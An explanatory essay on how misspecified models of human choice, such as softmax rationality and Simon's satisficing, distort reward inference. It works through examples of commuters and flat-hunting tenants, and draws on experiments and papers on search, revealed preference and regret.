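# Wrong models of human choice in reward learning: satisficing, utility maximisation and which errors are safer

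## Inferring values from choices, and what it means for the model to be wrong

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person values from their choices. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for the person. A machine can then use this function to act on the person's behalf. When the evidence is a sequence of actions, such as a driver's steering over a whole trip, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Engineers took an interest largely because reward functions are hard to write by hand. A formula for "drive well", for example, tends to leave out much of what a passenger cares about.

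Nobody observes values directly. An observer can record that someone took the train or preferred one draft of a letter to another, but many different sets of values could explain either choice. To infer values from choices, the observer needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with given values is to make a given choice. The choice models in common use are far simpler than people, so in practice they are all wrong in some cases.

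### From a choice to a reward function

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows where the choice model enters:

P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

The middle factor is the choice model, and the last is the prior, meaning how plausible each reward function was before anyone saw a choice. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied this rule to sequences of actions. They argued that behaviour usually carries too little information to single out one reward function, so the answer should be a probability distribution over reward functions.

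The oldest choice model assumes the person is a maximiser, who always picks the option with the highest expected utility (the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Each choice therefore rules out every reward function under which another available option was better, so a single mistake by the person can rule out the true one.

Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, allows for slips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common form for many kinds of human feedback, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. For a reward function r and a choice set C, the options from which the person is taken to have chosen, the probability of choosing option c is

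P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they become a maximiser. For sequences of actions, the model uses an option's long-run value instead of its reward. The long-run value is the reward now plus whatever the best possible behaviour would earn afterwards.

With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

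P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

Suppose a commuter can take a train or a bus, and an analyst is weighing two reward functions. Under "quiet", the train is worth 2 and the bus 1; under "cheap", the train is worth 1 and the bus 2. The analyst considers the two equally likely at first, and then the commuter takes the train. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 0.73 under "quiet" and 0.27 under "cheap", so the posterior probability of "quiet" is 0.73. A second train journey raises it to 0.88. From the first journey alone, an analyst who assumed β = 3 would have reached 0.95, and one who assumed the commuter was a maximiser would have been certain.

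Softmax choice allows for mistakes, unlike strict maximisation. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that someone who followed the rule exactly would still need perfect estimates of how good each option is. The randomness enters only when the person picks. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a different model, the satisficer, which *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) summarises as someone who searches for an option that meets an aspiration level and does not optimise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with an agent that has the information and computing power of real organisms.

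### When the choice model is wrong

A choice model is misspecified when it does not allow for the way the person really chooses. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) formalises this. Let g be the rule that really turns the person's reward function into behaviour, and f the rule that the analyst assumes. The analyst sees the behaviour g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and looks for a reward function R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). If f and g differ, the model is misspecified, even if the analyst finds an R that fits the behaviour perfectly.

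A reward function can fit a person's choices perfectly and still get their preferences wrong. Suppose the commuter prefers the train by 1 unit of reward but takes the bus out of habit on seven mornings in ten. An analyst who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 will conclude that the bus is better by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This reward function reproduces the commuter's behaviour exactly but reverses the preference. Another year of the same behaviour would make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

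In other cases no reward function fits the choices, and the mismatch can at least be detected in the data. A commuter who ignores small savings of time might choose the faster of two trips half the time when they differ by ten minutes, and 95% of the time when they differ by thirty. The analyst again assumes softmax choice with β = 1 and wants to estimate a single number, the reward of a saved minute. The ten-minute choices alone imply zero, and the thirty-minute choices alone imply about 0.098. Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting procedure, selects the value that makes all the observed choices together most probable, which here lies between the two. If the record holds equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the estimate is about 0.071. If nine in ten are ten-minute choices, it is about 0.031, even though the commuter behaves the same way in both records.

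Lecture notes from Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the general result. Write g for the true distribution of the data and f for the distribution that the model predicts at some setting of its unknowns. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(g‖f) = the average, over data drawn from g, of log(g/f)

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Maximising the likelihood therefore amounts, in the long run, to minimising this divergence. The procedure returns the reward function whose predicted choices lie closest to the real ones. Nothing in the calculation refers to the person's values, so nothing in it guarantees that the answer lies close to them.

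*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, by Steinhardt, compares a mis-specified model to a straight line fitted to part of a curve, where fitting a different part would have given a different line. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because there is too little data. More data fixes overfitting, but it can't make a straight line match a curve.

Misspecification is also distinct from ambiguity, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains. Even with a correct choice model, several reward functions usually fit a person's choices equally well. For example, adding 10 to the reward of both train and bus changes no softmax probability, so no number of journeys could reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless because it changes no decision either. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse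 Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that, in the same setting, if the person does choose by softmax with a known β, every reward function that fits perfectly ranks all plans of action in the same order. If the choice model is wrong, there is no guarantee that a reward function that fits perfectly ranks plans correctly.

Better models of human choice would help, and researchers have built many, but Skalse and Abate expect all of them to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Learning the choice model from the same behaviour raises other difficulties.

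### Predicting, recovering and acting

People use reward inference for different purposes, and a wrong model can serve one while failing another. A shop may only need to predict what its customers will buy. A psychologist may want to recover the reward function for its own sake. A machine that books someone's travel has to act well on the reward function it infers.

A model can predict choices well without recovering the values behind them, as the habitual bus passenger shows. In a less contrived case from Steinhardt, a shop models what its customers like to drink, using records that omit the weather. People buy cold drinks on warm days, so if some other item in the records rises and falls with the temperature, the model will attribute the taste for cold drinks to that item. It will predict well until that item stops tracking the temperature, but the quantity it fits is not the customers'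 utility function.

An inferred reward function can be close to the true one and still be a poor basis for action, depending on how closeness is measured. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a large constant moves the function far from the original, by the usual measure of distance, but changes no decision. Conversely, if a function's values are all tiny, flipping every sign barely moves it but reverses its ranking of plans. Testing the inferred function on held-out examples does not establish that it is good enough to act on, since a system that optimises it will steer towards situations unlike those in the test.

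Those new situations are the reason to infer a reward function. If a machine only had to do what the person did, in the same surroundings, it could copy the behaviour without inferring their values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) make this point in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and add that there are environments that amplify a small disagreement between the inferred and true reward functions. For example, if a ticket saves the commuter twenty minutes but paying for it reduces their reward by 1 unit, a machine that values a saved minute at 0.071 would buy the ticket, because the saving is worth 1.42, while one that uses the other estimate, 0.031, would value the saving at 0.62 and decline.

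### Regret, and what "safer" means

The measure that matters for action is regret, the true reward lost by optimising the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Let J(π) be the total reward that a plan of action π earns on average, counted by the person's true reward function. Then

regret = J(the best plan under the true reward) − J(the best plan under the inferred reward)

A machine that always books the bus for the habitual passenger has a regret of 1 per journey. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues in effect divide regret by the gap in value between the best and worst available plans, so that it can be compared across problems. On that scale the machine scores 1, the maximum, even though its model predicts the passenger's choices perfectly.

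One choice model is safer than another if it leads to lower regret once a system optimises what was inferred. Regret can be compared on average or in the worst case, and the two comparisons can favour different models. Suppose one model leads to a regret of 0.1 for each of a hundred people, while a rival leads to no regret for ninety-nine of them and a regret of 5 for the last. The rival is safer on average (0.05 against 0.1) but fifty times worse in the worst case. Any worst-case claim also has to specify the set of environments it covers. If that set includes every conceivable environment, Hong and colleagues' point about amplification applies and there is no useful bound.

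Ramachandran and Amir proved that the plan with the lowest expected regret is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. After one train journey in the first example, the mean reward is 1.73 for the train and 1.27 for the bus. Booking the train has an expected regret of 0.27, and booking the bus 0.73. But the probabilities come from the choice model. If that model is wrong, the probabilities are wrong too, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the regret the person will suffer.

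A wrong model of human choice need not ruin the inference. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that broke its assumptions, one that had not finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method still lost less reward than the earlier algorithm they compared it with. But *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of people with various biases in which assuming softmax choice by default impaired the inference far more than the differences between the biases did when the model was correct.

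A richer model of human choice is not automatically safer. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare and serious. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions, and two learners, both using the Bradley–Terry model, tried to recover the users' reward weights. One learner assumed that users weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. The other allowed for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give rare events too much weight. When the users were sensitive to risk, the simpler learner's regret stayed high, apparently because it fitted their caution by distorting the reward weights, while the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more data. When the users weighed outcomes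 by their actual probabilities, the simpler learner did better, because the other's additional parameters only slowed its learning. These simulations are preliminary and involved no human subjects, but they show that the better choice of model depends on how the users treat risk.

Some errors in a choice model do more harm than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, therefore suggests that a designer who cannot avoid error might deliberately favour the milder kinds. To do that, the designer needs to know which errors do the least harm once a system acts on the values it infers.

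## Reading a satisficer as a maximiser

Suppose a tenant has arranged to view four flats, A, B, C and D, worth 3, 6, 9 and 8 units of utility to them. They view the flats in that order and will take the first one worth at least 5, so they turn down A, take B and cancel the other two viewings. An analyst who knows only that the tenant chose B from these four flats, and who assumes the tenant is a maximiser, will wrongly conclude that B suits them better than C or D.

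The tenant is a satisficer with an aspiration level of 5. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations that maximising requires. A maximiser has to value every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, where the results are uncertain, know the probabilities. Simon proposed a cruder scale with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The chooser can then look for a good option instead of the best one, which takes far less work. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences for the next eight moves by each player. In two positions Simon tried, looking only for a clearly winning line meant examining fewer than 100 sequences.

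A scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, seems to misrepresent people's tastes. Someone selling a house may regard any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory and still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of Simon's replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. On this reading, the two values describe when the seller stops, and the seller can still prefer some satisfactory offers to others. This makes reward inference difficult, because the analyst wants to learn the seller's tastes but observes a decision to stop.

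The order of the options therefore matters. The market sets the order in which a house seller receives offers. But a chess player with several ways to force checkmate usually takes the first one they find, and Simon conceded that no theory predicted which one they would find first.

Simon also suggested that aspiration levels change with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. These adjustments leave only a few acceptable options when many are available, and ensure that something eventually becomes acceptable when few are. More persistent people widen the search before they lower their standards. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how simple a chooser's mechanisms could be and still produce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. He concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but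 do not, in general, optimise.

### Satisficing and the cost of search

An economist might answer that the tenant is maximising after all, once we count the cost of viewing flats. Suppose the tenant knows that a flat is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and that each viewing costs κ units of utility in time and trouble. If the best flat so far is worth a, one more viewing improves on it by an average of

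(10 − a)² / 20

and is worth making only if this exceeds κ. At κ = 1.25 the two are equal when a = 5. A maximiser with that search cost would take the first flat worth 5 or more, exactly as the satisficer does. The economists Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, prove a general version. If each search costs the same and the searcher knows how values are distributed, the best policy is a fixed threshold, which falls as search becomes more expensive and does not depend on the number of options.

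In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher Schmidtz (1992) denies that this makes the two rules the same. The satisficer stops because B is good enough. The maximiser who counts the effort of searching stops because the expected gain from looking further is no longer worth that effort. They may stop at the same flat, but they need different information to do so. The maximiser's information can take too much effort to collect. Schmidtz's example is toothpaste, where finding the exact point at which another brand is not worth trying would take more research than the choice justifies.

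Simon had worked out what a maximiser selling the house would need to know. The best price to hold out for on any day equals the amount the seller can expect if they refuse today and choose well on every later day. If a seller gets one offer on each of four days, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and can't return to a refused offer, they should hold out for 6.95 on the first day, 6.25 on the second and 5 on the third, and accept anything on the last. The seller needs virtually complete knowledge of future offers to compute these figures. Simon expected real sellers to start high, watch what came in and adjust.

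Schmidtz allows for maximising at another level. Someone who wants their life as a whole to go well has reason not to spend too much of it on house-hunting, so satisficing about houses can serve a larger plan. One acquaintance of Schmidtz's listed the features he wanted, resolved to buy the first house with 85% of them, and bought the first house he saw. Salant derives satisficing from the burden of following a complex rule, and measures complexity by the number of internal states a simple machine would need to carry out the rule. The rules that best balance utility against complexity are satisficing rules whose standard depends on what the chooser has already seen. Artinger and colleagues conclude from their survey that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can do very well when they are not.

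The dispute makes little difference to an analyst interpreting the tenant's past choice. On either account the tenant never compared B with C, so the choice is no evidence that B is better. The dispute matters more for predicting what the tenant would do in new conditions. If video tours cut the cost of a viewing to 0.2, the cost-counting maximiser's threshold rises to 8, and they will pass over B and take C. A tenant who simply wants a flat worth at least 5 will still take B.

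### What each model gets wrong

Suppose two analysts watch the tenant take B. Both initially believe that each flat is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. The first assumes that the tenant is a maximiser who compared all four flats. The second knows the viewing order and the aspiration level, and assumes that the tenant is a satisficer. The second analyst therefore learns that A is worth less than 5 and B at least 5, but learns nothing about C and D. The table shows the utilities each analyst would expect after this choice, and after the choice of a second tenant with the same tastes, a genuine maximiser who views all four flats and takes C.

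| Flat | True utility | Satisficer takes B: maximiser model | Satisficer takes B: satisficer model | Maximiser takes C: maximiser model | Maximiser takes C: satisficer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For the first tenant, both analysts recommend B, with a regret of 3, since C was available. Although the satisficer model is correct, it does not make up for the tenant having stopped early. It does give a one in four chance that C is better than B, and finding out C's true value before deciding would be worth 0.31 units on average. A machine built on this model would arrange a viewing of C if it could do so for less than that, whereas one built on the maximiser model would never arrange a viewing, because it would put the chance that C is better at zero.

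The two models also give different results if B becomes unavailable. Under the maximiser model, A, C and D are tied at 4, and picking one at random gives an average regret of 2.33. The satisficer model rules out A and leaves C and D tied, so a random pick gives an average regret of 0.5.

The satisficer model is wrong for the second tenant. It implies that B is worth less than 5 because the tenant passed it over, but B is worth 6 and the tenant liked C more. Suppose C and D both become unavailable, and a machine must choose between B and a room known to be worth 3. The satisficer model gives B an expected utility of 2.5, so a machine using it chooses the room, leaving the tenant 3 units worse off than with B. A machine using the maximiser model correctly chooses B, because its expected utility is then 4. The satisficer model would also justify giving up as much as 0.31 units of utility for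 a closer look at D, which the tenant has already seen and turned down.

The wrong model can still give the better recommendation by luck. If C alone falls through, the satisficer model ranks D highest, and D is the next best flat, while the correct model leaves A, B and D tied. This is luck because it depends on the viewing order. If the agent had shown D first, the satisficer model would have put it below 5 as well.

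So neither model is always the cautious one. An analyst who assumes a satisficer claims less about the flats that come after the chosen one but more about those that come before it, since "worth less than 5" is a stronger claim than "worse than the flat they took". For both kinds of tenant, the flat they took is better than every flat they had viewed before it. An analyst who can't tell which kind they are watching could keep that conclusion and discard the rest, provided they know the viewing order and the aspiration level doesn't change.

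### What a satisficer's choices can reveal

More data of the same kind will not fill the gap. Suppose the first tenant goes through the search again and again, in each of the 24 possible viewing orders. They take B in eight of them, C in eight and D in eight, because each of the three acceptable flats comes before the other two equally often. The choice frequencies are identical although the utilities are 6, 9 and 8. (An analyst who fitted softmax choice to these frequencies would conclude that the three flats are equally good.)

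*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) gives the general result for people who choose from options in a list. A choice rule is partition independent if cutting the list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. Every rule with this property is equivalent to maximising some preference ordering and breaking ties by position in the list, and the choices determine that ordering uniquely. Satisficing has the property. In the paper's version, the person takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option on the list if none is satisfactory, and the ordering has just two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The tenant may be quite sure that C is better than B, but if their aspiration level is fixed, their choices from lists of flats will never reveal it.

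A standard test of rationality won't distinguish the satisficer from a maximiser either. Rubinstein and Salant show that if the analyst can't see the order of the options and records only which ones the person ever takes from each set, the record satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. This axiom requires that if someone ever takes option A when B is available, then whenever a set contains both and they sometimes take B from it, they sometimes take A from it too. The satisficer therefore looks like a maximiser who is indifferent among the acceptable options.

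A fixed viewing order is worse for the analyst than a random one, because it produces a ranking that is consistent but false. Suppose the tenant always works down the same website listing, taking B if it is available, C if B is gone, and D if both are gone. The analyst records B over C over D over A and sees no contradiction, although the tenant's true ranking is C, D, B, A. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, satisficing predicts the same choices as maximising if the order never changes, but it can fit any choices at all if the order may change each time without the analyst seeing it. In the second case, the analyst can always assume that every option is acceptable and that the person saw the chosen one first. Caplin and Dean (2008) therefore argue that records of final choices cannot be used to study how people search.

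A satisficer's final choices may reveal their preferences only among options they find unacceptable. In Caplin and Dean's *Search, Choice, and Revealed Preference* (2010), a person who finds nothing acceptable searches the whole set and takes the best option, whereas Rubinstein and Salant's chooser takes the last. If a tenant chooses as Caplin and Dean describe, their choices can reveal which of two unacceptable flats they prefer. The analyst would then learn more about how the tenant ranks unacceptable flats than about how they rank acceptable ones.

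To learn more, the analyst has to watch the search. If the tenant views B and keeps looking with plenty of flats left, B is below their aspiration level. If they provisionally reserve one flat and later switch to another, they prefer the second. A record of the search also makes the theory testable. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives the predictions that people will choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at everything, and that they will be more likely to stop when the best option so far is better. The marketing study *A Satisficing Choice Model* collects search and choice data together because satisficing depends on the order in which people evaluate the options. But even a perfect record of the search leaves C and D unranked if the tenant would have stopped at either.

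Changes in the tenant's aspiration level can separate them. After a run of good viewings, the tenant may hold out for 7 and will then pass over B but take C or D. At 8.5 they will take only C. Combining the choices made at levels of 5, 7 and 8.5 gives the full ranking, C, D, B, A. The analyst has to assume that the tenant's standards changed while their tastes stayed the same. Caplin and Dean (2010) state the exact conditions under which choices from several settings are compatible with one utility function and a different threshold in each setting. They suggest that an analyst could collect choices where search is easy and standards are high, then apply the resulting ranking where search is hard and choices reveal less.

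A falling aspiration level can mislead an analyst who assumes a fixed one. For example, a tenant who initially wants a 9 might turn down D, become discouraged, lower their aspiration level to 6 and take B after D has gone to someone else. The analyst could explain these choices only by concluding that B is better than D, even though the tenant would much rather have had D.

### Watching people search

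Caplin and colleagues designed their experiment to record the search as well as the choice. They used amounts of money as options so that nobody could dispute their value, and wrote each amount in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. Finding the best one took effort, but the experimenters could tell whether a subject had missed it.

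In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. The failure rate rose from 7% with ten simple options to 65% with forty complicated ones. An analyst who assumed the students were strict maximisers would have inferred at least one false preference in every failed round.

The main version had 76 students and 1,066 choice sets. Students could change their selection at any time within two minutes, and their pay depended on which option they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. They therefore had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, so the sequence of selections records their search. When students switched, they nearly always chose a larger amount, with exceptions in 10% of rounds. For 68 of the 76, this pattern was more consistent than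 in 95% of simulations of random switching.

The students also tended to stop once they had found something good enough. With simple sums, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for ten options and $15.54 for forty; with complicated sums, it was $6.36 and $10.84. These thresholds match about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Caplin and colleagues fitted one threshold to everyone in the same condition, and a few students' decisions matched it poorly.

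The students' thresholds only partly fit a maximiser who counts search costs. Such a maximiser should settle for less when the sums are harder, and the students did. But the number of options should not affect its threshold, and the students held out for more when there were more options. Its threshold should also have fallen during the round, because payment at a random moment made late searching less valuable. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students' thresholds fell. They suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

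Caplin and colleagues tested whether errors in addition alone could explain the students' failures. They fitted a model in which people examine every option but misjudge each value by a random error, distributed so that the model is equivalent to softmax choice. For forty complicated options, the fitted model predicted failure in 44% of rounds and an average loss of $2.48, but the students failed in 81% of rounds and lost an average of $8.30. The model also predicted many more switches to worse options than the students made.

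This is good evidence that satisficing describes the students better than noisy maximising does, but weaker evidence that an analyst could safely infer their preferences from a satisficing model. If a student's threshold is fixed, any amount at which they stopped should be larger than any amount at which they kept looking. Caplin and colleagues checked such inferences against the actual dollar values and found that 24% were wrong. When they allowed the threshold to decline during the round, 32% were wrong.

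The order of search also affected what the students chose. About half of them (53%) worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. An analyst who saw only their final choices might infer that they preferred whatever was near the top. The experimenters could avoid that mistake because they knew that everyone prefers more money to less, but nobody has a similarly reliable way to rank flats.

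### How far other models of limited choice pin down preferences

Most choice records contain no search data, but economists have models of limited rationality that work from final choices alone. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) tests several of these models on data from two online experiments that the economist Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from all 11 menus of two or more dresses that can be made from a set of four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 of the 26 such menus that can be made from a set of five ponchos.

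Seventy per cent of the first group and half of the second chose exactly as if they were maximising a single ranking. That does not make them maximisers, since someone who satisfices in a fixed order would pass the same test. Akgün and Gerasimou concentrated on the rest, 82 people in the dress experiment and 167 in the poncho experiment, and compared three kinds of model:

- In shortlisting, the person eliminates some options by one criterion and chooses among the survivors by another.
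- In limited attention, the person has a stable ranking but applies it only to the options they notice, and removing an option they had not noticed does not change what they notice.
- Overwhelming choice replaces that last condition with a different one: an option that someone notices in a large menu is one they would also notice in any smaller menu that contains it.

The tenant who always works down the same listing is an example of limited attention. They notice A and B but not C, and taking C off the market doesn't change what they notice or choose.

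A model that could fit anything explains nothing, so Akgün and Gerasimou also ran each model on 10,000 simulated people who chose at random.

| Model | Dresses: people fitted perfectly | Dresses: random choosers fitted | Ponchos: people fitted perfectly | Ponchos: random choosers fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting (strictest version) | 5% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
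| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |

Limited attention fits the most people, but in the poncho experiment it also fits every random chooser, so its perfect score there is uninformative. Random choices rarely fit the strictest form of shortlisting, and few people's choices fit it.

Even a model that fits a person's choices may not narrow down what they want by much. Under limited attention, the choices of a typical subject in the dress experiment were compatible with well over a thousand combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention. Akgün and Gerasimou discarded any combination if another had the same ranking but assumed that the person noticed more. That left about 8 per subject for the dresses and 79 for the ponchos. For the tenant with the fixed listing, all 24 rankings of the four flats fit perfectly if the analyst assumes that the tenant notices only the flat they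 end up taking.

The maximiser model narrows down the possible rankings much further. If the analyst treats a subject's inconsistent choices, usually one or two, as mistakes, the remaining choices typically fit only one ranking. Most of these approximate fits were also closer than random choice would be likely to produce (68% of subjects in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment), while none of the fits under limited attention or overwhelming choice passed that test. So many of these nearly consistent choices probably reflect a real preference. But the inferred ranking can still be wrong, as with the tenant, whose choices from the fixed listing fit B, C, D, A with no mistakes. Nobody has checked the knitters' inferred rankings against which dresses they would have been happiest to wear.

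## Satisficing treated as noise, and misjudging how much noise there is

Most systems that infer rewards treat any choice short of the best as a random slip and do not model satisficing. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports that softmax choice is still the most common model of the people who give the feedback. Using softmax may lose nothing, because Jeon and colleagues derive it from a version of Simon's satisficing and conclude that the two are "in fact equivalent". If they are right, an analyst can model the tenant who takes the first good enough flat using softmax choice with a suitable β.

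### From a satisfactory average to softmax choice

Jeon and colleagues define a satisficer as a chooser whose average reward, over many choices from the same set, equals a threshold, whereas Simon's satisficer takes an option that reaches a threshold. They write their threshold as the best option's reward minus a shortfall, ε.

Many patterns of choice have the same average. To select one, Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. An analyst who knows only the average should assume the most spread-out pattern consistent with it, because any other pattern would add information that the analyst does not have. Entropy measures the spread. If p(c) is the probability of choosing option c, the entropy is

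H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

The task is to maximise H while keeping the average reward at r_max − ε, where r_max is the reward of the best option, and keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. Jeon and colleagues cite Jaynes for the solution, but the method of Lagrange multipliers gives it in a few lines. The method adds each constraint to H, multiplied by an unknown number. With β for the average reward and μ for the sum of the probabilities, this gives

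L = −Σ p(c) · log p(c) + β · (Σ p(c) · r(c) − r_max + ε) + μ · (Σ p(c) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(c) is zero:

−log p(c) − 1 + β · r(c) + μ = 0

Solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = exp(μ − 1) · exp(β · r(c))

The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every option. Since the probabilities sum to 1, it must equal 1 / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), which gives softmax choice. Every other distribution that satisfies the constraints has lower entropy. The multiplier β is the rationality coefficient.

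The shortfall ε determines β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This is because the average reward increases with β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the softmax rule, which is positive unless all the options are equally good. As ε approaches zero, β grows without limit. β is 0 if ε equals the average loss from choosing at random, and negative if the person does worse than random.

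### Where the equivalence fails

When the tenant with an aspiration level of 5 views the four flats in random order, they take B, C and D a third of the time each and never take A. Their average utility is 7.67, a shortfall of 1.33. The softmax rule with the same average has a β of about 0.28.

| Flat | Utility | Satisficer's probability | Softmax probability (β = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.08 |
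| B | 6 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| C | 9 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| D | 8 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Average utility | | 7.67 | 7.67 |

The averages agree, but the softmax chooser sometimes takes A, and takes C more than twice as often as B. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* says the softmax rule captures an important fact about people, that they make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The tenant's choices do not show this pattern among the acceptable flats. The tenant ends up with B, which is 3 units worse than C, exactly as often as with D, which is 1 unit worse than C.

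The mismatch arises because Simon applies the threshold to each option, whereas Jeon and colleagues restate it as a threshold on the average. If an analyst applies the principle of maximum entropy to Simon's condition, that every flat the tenant takes is worth at least 5, the most spread-out pattern gives B, C and D a third each, which is what the tenant does. The principle is compatible with satisficing, but it leads to softmax choice only if the analyst knows the average and nothing else.

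A softmax rule can reproduce the tenant's choices if it replaces their utilities with Simon's two-valued scale, giving B, C and D a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, and lets β grow without limit. No softmax rule with finite rewards and finite β fits exactly. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) sets out the conditions that Duncan Luce showed to be equivalent to softmax choice. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the odds between two options must not depend on what else is available. The tenant meets the second condition among acceptable flats, since the odds between any two are always even, but breaks the first by never taking A when an acceptable flat is on offer.

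The matching β also changes with the flats on offer, even though the tenant does not.

| Flats available | What the satisficer takes | Shortfall ε | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B, C or D, equally often | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| A, C, D | C or D, equally often | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| B, C, D | B, C or D, equally often | 1.33 | 0 |
| A, B | always B | 0 | infinite |

The tenant looks completely random when every flat is acceptable, and like a perfect maximiser when only one is. Satisficing and softmax choice are therefore not equivalent descriptions of a person, because a fixed aspiration level does not correspond to a fixed β. An analyst who estimated β from one set of flats and applied it to another could be wrong by any amount.

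The derivation does justify the softmax rule for a narrower task, predicting the tenant's choices when their utilities and average shortfall are already known. Under the rule, the logarithm of a choice's probability is β · r(c) minus a constant, so its average depends only on the average reward of the person's choices. That average is a standard measure of predictive accuracy, so by this measure the rule predicts satisficers as well as true softmax choosers with the same average reward. The guarantee does not cover reward inference, which works back from choices to unknown utilities.

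An analyst who fits softmax choice to the tenant's record will rate B, C and D as equal and exaggerate how bad A is. The fit keeps improving as A's utility falls, so only the analyst's prior assumptions limit how low the estimate goes. If the analyst allows utilities from 0 to 10 and uses the matching β of 0.28, the best fit puts B, C and D at 10 and A at 0. A machine with these utilities would choose at random among B, C and D, with an average regret of 1.33, so the tenant would do no better with its help than without it.

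The exaggerated gap between A and the other flats could do more harm. Suppose an application has a 90% chance of securing C but otherwise leaves the tenant with A. The application is worth 8.4 units on average. The machine values it at 9 and B at 10, so it takes B, and the tenant loses 2.4 units on average.

The viewing order may also be random but uneven. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) describes satisficers who search in an order drawn from a fixed distribution. If the letting agent likes to show B early, the tenant might take B 60% of the time and C and D 20% each. An analyst who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 would conclude that B is better than C by log 3, or 1.10 units, when in fact C is better than B by 3 units.

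### When a wrong β matters

If a person really does choose by softmax and the analyst only gets β wrong, the error may do no harm. Because β multiplies the rewards, doubling β and halving every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that comparisons therefore cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards. An analyst with plenty of data who assumes a β twice the true value will infer rewards half as large as the true ones, and these lead to the same decisions. Theorems confirm that the error is harmless in the limit of unlimited data.

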